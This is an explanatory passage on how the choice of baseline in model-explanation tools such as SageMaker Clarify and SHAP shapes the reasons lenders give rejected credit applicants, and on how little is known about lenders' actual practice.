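Lenders that use standard explanation software also encounter its developer's ideas about suitable comparisons. Amazon tells users of SageMaker Clarify, its tool for explaining models, that the choice of baseline is crucial because the same prediction can have different explanations depending on the baseline. Amazon often recommends a baseline that carries little information, such as an average record. If the user doesn't supply a baseline, the software builds one by clustering the input data.

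Amazon also describes more informative baselines, such as comparing a rejected college applicant with others from a similar demographic background. A lender should be wary of copying that example, because the comparison would hide any penalty for the shared background.

SHAP's developers give more advice about the size of the background data than about who should be in it. For the general-purpose version, they suggest using the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference value or a *k*-means summary for larger ones. For tree-based models, they recommend 100 to 1,000 random records.

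In credit scoring, the training set may match neither of the groups in the official interpretation. According to Nair and colleagues, lenders often build their models from records of current and past customers, because they need to know who defaulted. The lender approved these people, so the data leave out most of the applicants it turned down and include many who passed easily. A lender that followed SHAP's advice would compare declined applicants with its customers. It would then need to check whether the resulting reasons were substantially similar to those from one of the approved methods.

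Lenders' actual practice is harder to establish. Nair and colleagues, writing from inside a large bank, say that near-maximum references are common but give no figures. Wells Fargo applied to patent the procedure, but the application doesn't show that the bank uses it. Shanklin and colleagues chose not to analyze several other tools, including those from the lender Upstart and the software companies Fiddler and H2O.ai, because less detail is available about how these tools work. Applicants can't easily find out by comparing their notices either, since a notice that lists only "length of credit history" could have come from any of these comparisons.
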